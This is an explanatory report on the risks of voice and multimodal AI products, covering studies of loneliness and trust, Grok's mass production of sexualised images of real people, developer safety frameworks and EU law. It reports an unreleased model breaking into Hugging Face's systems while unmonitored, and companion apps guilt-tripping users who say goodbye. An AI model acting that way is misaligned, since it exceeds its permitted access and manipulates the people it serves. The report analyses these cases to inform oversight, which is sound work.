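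In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, though the share was slightly higher among heavy users. The survey could easily have missed the people most attached to the native voice, because answering was optional and the survey appeared only on the website, while the voice was at first available only on phones.

### Can a voice help someone who is lonely?

A voice could help people who would otherwise have nobody to talk to at night, because a spoken conversation with an AI may feel more like company than text does. Participants in the MIT trial were less lonely on average after four weeks. The first analysis also found that people who began with high dependence or problematic use improved more with the engaging voice than with text. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a similar benefit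 from Replika, an AI companion app.

Some people may also have good reasons to prefer confiding in an AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people what they expected from sharing an emotional experience with a human or an AI. On average, they expected the AI to be less judgmental and better at keeping a confidence, but they expected more emotional support from a human. A person who is ashamed of something may talk to an AI when they would otherwise tell no one.

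But this relief may come at the expense of other relationships. Participants in the MIT trial also had less contact with other people by the end. Using data from the same trial, Shi and colleagues found that daily conversations with an AI shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. In separate experiments, five-minute typed conversations with an AI made people more willing to choose one again, whether or not they had initially wanted an AI.

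Those experiments also cast doubt on whether AI is a good substitute for human support when people have nobody else. Participants first said whether they wanted a human or an AI, and then received one or the other at random. AI support got better ratings than human support only among participants who had asked for an AI. Many lonely people turn to an AI because no human is available, so they may resemble the participants who wanted a human and got an AI.

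None of this settles whether a voice helps or harms lonely people. The MIT trial had no group without a chatbot, so loneliness and social contact may have fallen for other reasons, such as the time of year. The apparent benefit of the engaging voice came from an analysis that adjusted for time spent, and the revised paper reports no significant effect of voice. The shift in preferences depended on the topic, and the five-minute conversations involved no speech.

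Unlike the MIT trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared using a chatbot with another activity. For three weeks, some of its 183 participants talked to a companion chatbot every day while the others played word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming. An AI companion is therefore not necessarily harder to give up than other phone pastimes, at least for people who did not seek it out.

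The people who do seek out companion chatbots may be more vulnerable. The same 2026 paper describes a study of students who used one, 90 percent of whom were lonely, a far higher share than in comparable groups of students. A trial that measures average effects in typical adults could miss harm to some of these users and benefit to others. None of the trials was designed to study teenagers, so they offer little guidance on whether a voice affects younger users differently.

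### Voice, personality, memory and time

A voice product differs from a text chatbot in several ways, and the MIT trial only partly separated their effects. Comparing its neutral and engaging voices isolates the effect of personality. The engaging voice used more emotional language, but users did not use more in return, and personality had no significant effect on loneliness or dependence. Comparing text with either voice isolates the effect of voice less well, because the researchers varied the personality of the voices but not of the text. Including an engaging text chatbot would have shown whether voice or personality caused any difference.

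All the groups had access to memory, so it cannot explain the differences between them, but the trial also cannot show what effect memory has. In 2024, OpenAI suspected that a model that remembers personal details and completes tasks for its user could encourage over-reliance. Voice and memory together might affect people more than either does alone, and only a trial that varied both could measure this interaction.

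Time spent using ChatGPT has the clearest link with harm. The participants who used it most had significant falls in social contact and significant rises in dependence and problematic use. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as heavy use to loneliness. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the top tenth of users by time. This is weak evidence that a lively voice and freedom of topic keep some people talking longer, as the deployment view predicts, because spoken exchanges may take more time than written ones with the same content.

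Researchers could separate these causes by varying four things independently: voice or text, neutral or engaging personality, memory on or off, and a daily time limit or none. If each of the 16 resulting groups were as large as those in the MIT trial, about 1,750 people would need to finish the study, which would require about 4,500 recruits at the same dropout rate. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily run a study of this size.

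Adding a face would double the number of groups again. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes a system that connects an animated avatar to existing commercial voice services, which could make such studies easier. Researchers could give two groups the same voice and show a face to only one. The shopping experiment suggests that the combination can influence choices, but these trials have not tested whether a face makes an AI companion harder to leave.

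Companies can also discourage people from leaving with words alone. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with manipulative messages. Some messages made the user feel guilty, and others hinted that the user was about to miss something. In an experiment with the general public, these tactics significantly increased engagement. A spoken appeal might be harder to ignore than a written one, and researchers could test this by giving people the same message in both forms.

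## How does a combined product change who uses AI and what they believe about it?

In May 2024, many people talked to ChatGPT for the first time and admired a voice they thought was GPT-4o's. They were hearing the old voice pipeline, which had been in the app for months. OpenAI had just given paying subscribers GPT-4o for text and images, but had not yet released its voice. Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*, found the mistake unsurprising because the app showed "4o" above a headphones icon that started a spoken conversation, and most people don't distinguish a model from the features around it. On 16 May, OpenAI added a message explaining that the new voice was still to come.

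If spoken use rose after the announcement, the publicity must have caused the increase by making people aware that the voice feature existed. The voice available to the public had not improved that week, and only OpenAI and a few partners could use the new one.

Researchers use the term capability overhang for abilities that a model has before people discover or use them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied the term to GPT-4 in a passage that Willison quotes. He thought neither OpenAI nor its partners knew at release how much the model could do, so they did not know the full range of plausible misuses. The overhang in May 2024 was milder, since OpenAI already knew about its voice feature and only users had overlooked it. A combined product can quickly end this kind of overhang by showing an ability to people who would never have looked for it. People may then mistakenly attribute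 any harm that follows to a new model.

People who confuse a product's parts can also blame one part for another's faults. Two months earlier, Willison had seen people bring up absurd historical pictures from Google's Gemini image tool when discussing Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model that had nothing to do with those pictures.

### Who is talking to ChatGPT?

OpenAI's July 2026 count of 150 million people a week includes users of Dictation, which turns speech into a typed message, so fewer people than that hold spoken conversations. The company's examples of use include getting hands-free help, practising languages, telling bedtime stories and chatting on the way to work. Free users get a smaller version of GPT-Live, so price keeps few people away.

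The number of voice users does not show whether voice brings new people to AI. Of 100 people who start talking to an assistant, 70 might previously have typed the same requests, 20 might still type but now also talk while driving, and 10 might never have used AI before. The company could truthfully report 100 voice users, but only 30 would be using AI more than before, including the 10 new users.

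Speech and a camera seem most likely to attract young children, older people and people who read little. This is a plausible guess, because OpenAI's announcement does not break down its count by age, literacy or earlier use. Parents can decide whether their teenager may use ChatGPT Voice, which suggests that OpenAI expects teenagers to use it but does not show how many do.

The evidence that people use AI differently when they speak to it is somewhat better. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI opponent. The spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than the typed ones, but they also covered a wider range of ideas. Speaking may not have caused these differences, because if the students chose how to debate, the more talkative ones may have preferred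 to speak.

On 23 September 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Voice access to connected apps, including email, calendars and the workplace messaging service Slack (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways*). Hall calls the earlier lack of such connections "a big disconnect" for people who used voice, which suggests that typed requests already had them. If so, the update gave ChatGPT as a whole no new ability. But it made mishearing more consequential, because a system that mishears a name can now put the wrong person in someone's calendar as well as give a wrong answer.

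### Does a voice make AI seem more human or more accurate?

*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding a voice to the same information. In the study, 1,485 American adults saw 20 ready-made questions about cooking, travel, careers, illness and medicines, with answers that appeared to come from an AI system. Half the participants only read the answers, while the other half also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud.

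People who heard the voice rated the system as more humanlike and its answers as more accurate. The effect was similar in all four age groups, from 18 to 77. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, gave lower ratings for human-likeness, accuracy and trust overall. So if voice brings in older users, average trust among users will rise even if no individual changes their mind.

This is good evidence that a voice can make people think better of an answer without improving it. But the participants clicked on prepared questions and could not reply, so the study can't show what happens in a long conversation, where people have more chances to notice mistakes.

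*Disclosure By Design* (2026) calls the move from text to voice "a discontinuous jump in risk". It cites earlier research in which synthetic speech gave people a stronger impression of a person than text did, even when they knew the speech was artificial. "Jump" seems too strong, because experiments with other humanlike features have found modest and uneven effects.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment with about 2,400 people that varied a chatbot's design and how sociably it conversed. Compared with the least humanlike version, changing only the design raised ratings of how humanlike the chatbot seemed by about 0.20 points, and changing only the conversation raised them by 0.18. Changing both raised them by 0.39, almost exactly the sum, so there was no sign that the two cues reinforced each other. Even the most humanlike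 version did not seem significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious. The effects on trust and engagement differed between countries.

The finding on competence seems to conflict with the higher accuracy ratings that Cohn and colleagues found. However, the two experiments changed different features, and one asked about the accuracy of answers while the other asked about the competence of the chatbot. A voice may also have an effect that friendlier design does not.

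Text alone can make a system seem more human. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight versions of an AI adviser, varying whether its photograph, name and writing style were human or machine-like. Writing style mattered most, but differences between the versions explained only 1.6 percent of the variation in how humanlike people found the adviser. The literature review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found mixed results for trust. In several of the experiments it covers, cues such as voice, appearance and conversational style had no effect on trust, or had one only under certain conditions. The studies averaged 197 participants, so they could easily have missed small effects.

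#### Surveys before and after GPT-4o

Two surveys suggest that the public did not become more likely to see AI as conscious after GPT-4o, an assistant that could talk and laugh, was released in May 2024. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) surveyed 410 American adults in July and August 2024. About 43 percent rated ChatGPT as having no conscious experience at all, up from 33 percent in a survey 13 months earlier. The median rating was 6 out of 100, compared with 16 in the earlier survey, according to *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025).

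The change is the opposite of what was predicted, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a voice. The later survey included an extra task, which may have influenced the answers, and few participants could have used GPT-4o's voice, which became widely available only later that year. At most, the comparison suggests that the demonstrations and their publicity did not cause a large rise in the belief that machines are conscious.

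An AI's own statements seem to have little influence on whether people think it can suffer. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* describes an experiment in which people rated an AI's capacity to suffer before and after playing a game with it. The AI said it was sentient, but most people thought it was pretending, and their ratings barely changed.

### Do changed beliefs change what people do?

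Colombatto and colleagues also measured behaviour by asking participants 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. Participants answered, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer, and could then change their own. The advice came from earlier participants, so the researchers knew how good it was. Participants switched 58 percent of the time when the advice contradicted their first answer.

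People who considered ChatGPT more conscious were no more likely to follow its advice (the correlation was −0.10). They did say they trusted ChatGPT more in general, which is a reason to be wary of studies that only ask about trust. Belief in ChatGPT's intelligence correlated strongly with following its advice. The advice hardly changed participants' accuracy, because it was right only 62 percent of the time, about as often as the participants themselves.

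Together with the experiment by Cohn and colleagues, this suggests that a voice may matter more by making the system seem right than by making it seem alive. But neither study tested whether a voice changes people's opinions of the system and thereby makes them more likely to take its advice. Cohn and colleagues changed the voice and measured opinions, while Colombatto and colleagues measured opinions and advice-taking but changed neither the voice nor the opinions.

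A humanlike voice does not always lead people to treat the system more like a person. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a four-week trial of ChatGPT, participants disclosed more about themselves in text than by voice. The researchers suggest that people who type can imagine whatever personality suits them, while a voice already conveys one.

None of these studies tests whether people's beliefs about AI affect votes or laws. Governments have instead responded to visible harm, most clearly after a chatbot with a new picture-editing feature became available to users of a social network.

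### Sexualised images from Grok

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, owns both the chatbot Grok and the social network X. From December 2025, people on X could ask Grok to edit a photograph, and Grok posted the result publicly in the same thread. Many people used this to make strangers appear undressed.

People could already make such images. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, divide the older process into four steps: finding a tool, uploading a picture of the target, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere. On X, users could do all four with a single public request. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh argues that the platform's problem with such images went well beyond Grok, and quotes a post asking readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes.

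Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from then on, about 14 times as many. These totals include non-sexualized images. xAI had also introduced the editing feature in December, so the totals can't separate the feature's effect from that of Musk's post.

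#### How many images were sexualised?

Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images. It classified 12,995 as sexualised and estimated from this that there were about 3 million in total, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports a separate analysis of more than 20,000 images. An earlier article in The Decoder gives an hourly count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh.

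| Source of estimate | What it counted | Share of Grok's images | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | 41% | 200,000 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 273,000 |
| AI Forensics | People in minimal attire | 53% | Not given |
| Genevieve Oh | Sexually suggestive or revealing images | Not given | 161,000 |

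The samples are so large that chance explains very little of the difference between 41 and 65 percent. Most of it probably comes from the definitions, since the higher figure includes men and children and counts anyone in swimwear or underwear. The methods classified pictures without checking consent, so some of the images may show people who had asked for an edit of their own photograph. Even so, each estimate implies that Grok was posting well over 100,000 sexualised images a day.

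The figure for children is less precise. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives the figure as "at least" 23,000, but it is a central estimate, not a minimum.

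For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok produced more images than that in less than a day, though the totals don't show which did more harm, because an explicit video may well do more damage than a photograph with an altered outfit.

#### After the restrictions

On 8 January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation to paying users, which significantly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still generated images without a subscription. The following week, X said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. CNN's *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026) describes Grok toning down images or replacing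 them with a written description, even for subscribers. Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Its app and website kept generating sexual images in private.

To measure what was left on X, Fontana and colleagues collected 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March and examined about 50,000 in which it had made an image. A model flagged suspicious cases and a human reviewer checked them. In 1,526 of these conversations, or 3.05 percent, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had supplied it. Excluding users who presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94 percent.

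The 65 percent and 3 percent figures measure different things, so they don't show how much the restrictions reduced the problem. The January counts classified whatever was in a picture, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request and a matching result. They had no sample from before the restrictions, so they could not say whether abuse had risen or fallen. But they found abuse throughout the period, so the restrictions had not stopped it.

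The abuse was also concentrated, with nine of the 839 users accounting for a fifth of the cases. Many requests looked harmless when read alone. In 28 percent of cases, the user wanted a particular costume, typically shown in a second picture, so a text-only filter could miss the purpose. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals, but this figure is rough because the model that labelled people's public roles was right only about half the time.

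IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that the problem persisted. The British regulator opened an investigation into X in January and narrowed it in October to X's duties on illegal content, without reaching any findings, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). An EU investigation also remains open, and an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

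### Is this "only" deployment?

The Grok case strongly favours the deployment view over the capability view. Software could already undress people in photographs, but the surge in these images began when a mass audience found a way to make them inside an app they already used. Some of those users would otherwise have turned to a separate tool, so some of the images would have been made anyway. But even if that were true of half of the 1.8 million sexualised images of women, Grok added 900,000 in nine days.

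Putting the tool inside X raised expected harm by increasing the number of attempts (N) and probably also the damage from each success (h). Grok posted each image where the target and the target's acquaintances could see it, and an identical picture that never left its maker's phone would have caused much less distress.

The case also gives the safeguard view some support. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and argues that the company had removed its guardrails or never built them. Deployment increased the harm from this existing weakness, but a chatbot that refused such requests could have reached just as many people and produced far fewer of these images.

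Saying that an effect comes "only" from deployment is therefore correct, but it makes the effect sound smaller than it is. The same arithmetic applies to harms too rare for the four-week trial of ChatGPT to detect. If talking to an AI seriously harmed one user in 10,000, it would harm 15,000 people out of 150 million users. Halving the number of users would halve the harm without any change to the model, but it would also take the product away from millions of people who benefit from it.

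Sceptics are right that such harm is often easier to reduce than harm from a new ability. X cut the number of images within days by limiting the feature to paying users, without retraining Grok. But people still knew the edits were possible, and anyone could still make them privately in the Grok app. The fall in public images may therefore overstate the fall in use, since nobody outside the company can count the private ones.

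## When does adding a modality require a new risk assessment?

When xAI added picture editing to X, the harm came from a new feature, a huge audience and weak refusals. None of these would necessarily trigger a new risk assessment under the leading developers' safety frameworks, which are their own policies for managing catastrophic risks. Under the frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the usual reason to test a model again is that it has become more capable, and a new modality counts mostly as a possible sign of that.

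### Switching on a camera

Suppose a company adds a camera to a voice assistant that it has already assessed, without retraining the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to test any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address. The examples include every frontier model and "significant new features" that make an earlier report on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applicable. Adding camera input could count as such a feature. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides.

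The group did review the launch of GPT-Live, and OpenAI promised to reassess the cybersecurity safeguards before giving the voice models more tools. The connected apps added in September seem close to the kind of tool OpenAI meant, unless the voice model reaches them only through the text model behind it.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first public release of a new frontier model. Google repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the change could undermine the case that the risks are acceptable. To decide, Google considers the model's origin, size, modality and benchmark scores, and may run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. Adding a camera would therefore count in favor of a new assessment but would not by itself require one.

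Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies mainly on regular reports. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of all its publicly available models. It publishes an extra analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or if a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. If adding a camera to a model met neither condition, Anthropic could wait until the next regular report to cover it, and people might have used it for months by then.

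These rules call for thorough tests mainly when a company already suspects that a new modality has made its model more dangerous, but the company has to test the model to find out. Google's lighter tests are a sensible way to address this if they include the new modality. A written biology quiz, for example, can't show whether adding a camera increases risk, because the model would get the same score with the camera on or off.

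OpenAI has already misjudged a model in this way. In 2026, during testing, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company now requires close monitoring of reinforcement learning on its more capable models, and of Astra whenever it uses tools. This adds about 20 percent to the computing cost.

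In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced required reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before it moves to the public. Because those reviews depend on who will get the model, they are closer to the deployment view than a capability threshold is.

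### What happened to persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked catastrophic risks. Persuasion had been the only one of the four tracked risks that the company tested in audio for GPT-4o. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is severe only if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria and said it would rely on other measures, such as banning political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse.

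Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the clearer categories in OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework, while others worried about what the company had weakened. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence for no longer measuring persuasion risk, since a single conversation has modest effects and a voice model seems unlikely to cause thousands of deaths by changing people's politics. But without measurements, the company may not notice if the risk grows. AI has become considerably more persuasive in writing since 2024, and the tests of GPT-4o's voice are now very old.

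The category partly returned in May 2026, when OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. It lists harmful manipulation, such as election interference, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. However, OpenAI has no risk levels for manipulation yet and calls its approach exploratory. It thinks monitoring products after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

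Monitoring works well for catching a network of fake accounts, which no laboratory test would reveal, but it is a poor way to find out whether voice persuades people more than text does, because users choose between the two themselves. Google still sets a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, so the two companies now differ on whether to measure that risk in advance.

### Releasing GPT-4o in stages

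A developer can also add modalities one at a time and watch what happens. GPT-4o reached the public over more than ten months.

| Date | What people could use | Published safety assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Text and image input, text output | A summary in the announcement |
| 30 July 2024 | Voice, for a small group of subscribers | Still only the summary |
| 24 September 2024 | Voice, for paying subscribers more widely | System card of 8 August |
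| 12 December 2024 | Live video and screen sharing | System card of 8 August, after tests that included video |
| 25 March 2025 | Images made by GPT-4o itself | Addendum on image generation |

Outside testing ran from early March to late June 2024, so the first release came in the middle of it. OpenAI started with 10 testers, who tried single exchanges in audio and text. The second phase had 30 testers and added image input and longer conversations. The third had 65 and added image output. In the last phase, 65 testers used live voice and video in the iPhone app. Testers had therefore tried image output at least nine months before the public got it.

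It made sense to release text and image input before voice, because OpenAI found that text and image input posed no risks beyond those it had described for earlier models, while speech raised new problems such as voice imitation. Safety was only part of the reason for the wait, however. When OpenAI postponed the first voice release by a month in June, it said it needed to improve the model's refusals and prepare its servers for millions of users.

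A small first release tends to reveal common failures but miss rare ones. If a voice seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users would have about a 10 percent chance of including even one case. A million users would include about 100 cases, but someone would still have to recognise that the voice had caused them.

#### The missing scorecard

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI committed to indicating its current levels of risk before and after safeguards. When it released GPT-4o five months later, OpenAI said it had evaluated the model under the framework and that no category exceeded medium risk, but it published neither the tests nor a scorecard. Critics said OpenAI had not met its explicit commitment to provide a scorecard. One added that a scorecard would not have been very reassuring anyway, because the thresholds were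 too high and the framework did not cover use inside the company.

The scorecard appeared with the system card on 8 August, 87 days after the launch and nine days after the first subscribers got the new voice. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* listed GPT-4o among the releases for which the company had published its findings. Those findings were public by the time most subscribers got the new voice, but people had been using the model for text and images for almost three months before they could check OpenAI's reasoning.

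### Modalities in EU law

The EU's AI Act makes modality a legal criterion, though rarely the decisive one. The Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to take extra steps, including evaluating the models and reducing the risks. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII. These include the types of input and output the model handles, its size, its training data, its test results, the tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it.

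A flagship assistant will usually exceed the computing threshold already, so adding camera input would not change its status. The modality criterion matters more for a smaller model with unusual abilities. Wide deployment can also count towards a designation under the criteria on users, even if the model is not especially capable.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use modality to help decide which models are general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify even above that threshold, because its task is too narrow. A native voice model could therefore fall under the rules for general-purpose models. In a pipeline, the transcription model would not, but the language model probably would.

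Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Connecting a voice model to a separate vision model may involve no training, so this test would not cover a common way of adding a modality.

#### After a model changes

The EU's code of practice comes closer to covering such changes. The code is a voluntary way to comply with these duties, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it. A company that signs its safety chapter must update its report on a model if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, access to additional tools, and a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems. If the company makes the change deliberately,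 it must finish the new assessment before release. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

Under the code, a new camera would not automatically require a new assessment, but the company could not ignore it just because the model was the same. The code's rule is broader than one based on capability alone, though the company still makes the first judgement about whether the change is material.

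These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amending law that banned tools for undressing people did not change these dates, but it postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

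#### Reading emotions from a voice

One rule in the EU AI Act depends directly on modality. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, but not from the content of written text.

A school could therefore use a tutor that detects frustration in what a pupil types, but it could break the law by using one that detects frustration in the pupil's voice. The ban stops a call centre from tracking its employees' anger by voice, but not its customers' anger. Emotion recognition outside work and education generally counts as high-risk, so most of the rules for it have been postponed to December 2027.

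This seems a reasonable place to draw a line, because people can choose their words more easily than they can control their voices. But voice systems often don't respond to distress unless their developers instruct them to, and the rule could discourage developers who sell to schools from adding this useful ability. The safety exception may permit a response to a pupil in danger, but probably not to one who is showing ordinary frustration.

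#### A trigger based on features

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, addresses this question more directly for the largest platforms. They must assess their risks every year, and also before they introduce any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A new feature can require an assessment whatever model is behind it. The Commission's open investigation of X is partly about whether the company made such an assessment before it deployed Grok's features. If the rule had worked as intended, it would have applied to the picture editor before anyone used it. The rule doesn't cover an assistant just because it can see and talk. The service must be a platform or search engine large enough to fall under the law.

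### Assess the model or the product?

Some of a combined product's capabilities and dangers come from outside its models. When Wang and colleagues changed only the software connecting two models, the system completed far more telephone tasks. Jones and colleagues made individually safe models harmful by using them together. Testing each model alone would have missed both effects, as well as Grok's posting of its pictures in public.

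OpenAI partly accepted this argument for GPT-Live. It ran its everyday safety tests with the text model connected, and its testers also looked at scams, manipulation and emotional reliance. But its finding on catastrophic risks covered only the voice models working alone.

One argument for assessing models is that one thorough assessment by the developer costs less than having every company that uses the model repeat it. A model may be inside thousands of products, most of them from small companies that could not run a biology trial or obtain a version of the model that never refuses. Model assessment can also start earlier than product assessment. The model that broke into Hugging Face was not in any product, so a rule that applied only to products would not have covered it.

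Testing every configuration of a product is also impractical. Suppose an assistant accepts any combination of four kinds of input, answers in any combination of three kinds of output, can have any of five tools switched on, and can pass work to one of three text models. It has 15 × 7 × 32 × 3 = 10,080 possible configurations. Automated tests of refusals could cover many of these, but an eight-week laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues could cover only one or two, and the developer might have replaced the model by the time the trial ended.

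Testing the inputs, outputs and tools only in pairs would be much less work. These 12 features form 66 pairs, so testing each pair with three text models would take 198 tests. But some failures occur only when three parts are combined. Most of the models that Pan and colleagues tested did worst when a request combined three modalities, so a developer would have to add at least the most common three-way combinations.

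Adding a modality is a strong reason to repeat tests of refusals, because protections often weaken when requests combine modalities, and the tests delay a release by days rather than months. It is a weaker reason to repeat an expensive trial of whether the system helps people develop weapons, unless the modality supplies information that a user could not easily put into words, as a photograph of a failed experiment might. If a feature will suddenly reach millions of people, the company needs to check who will use it and how quickly it can switch the feature off.

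Responsibility is harder to assign when the parts come from different companies. A developer can now attach another company's text model to GPT-Live's voice. OpenAI has assessed the voice and the other company may have assessed the text model, but neither can test every pairing its customers might create. Only the developer who combines them knows what the finished product can do, but that developer often has the least money and expertise to test it.
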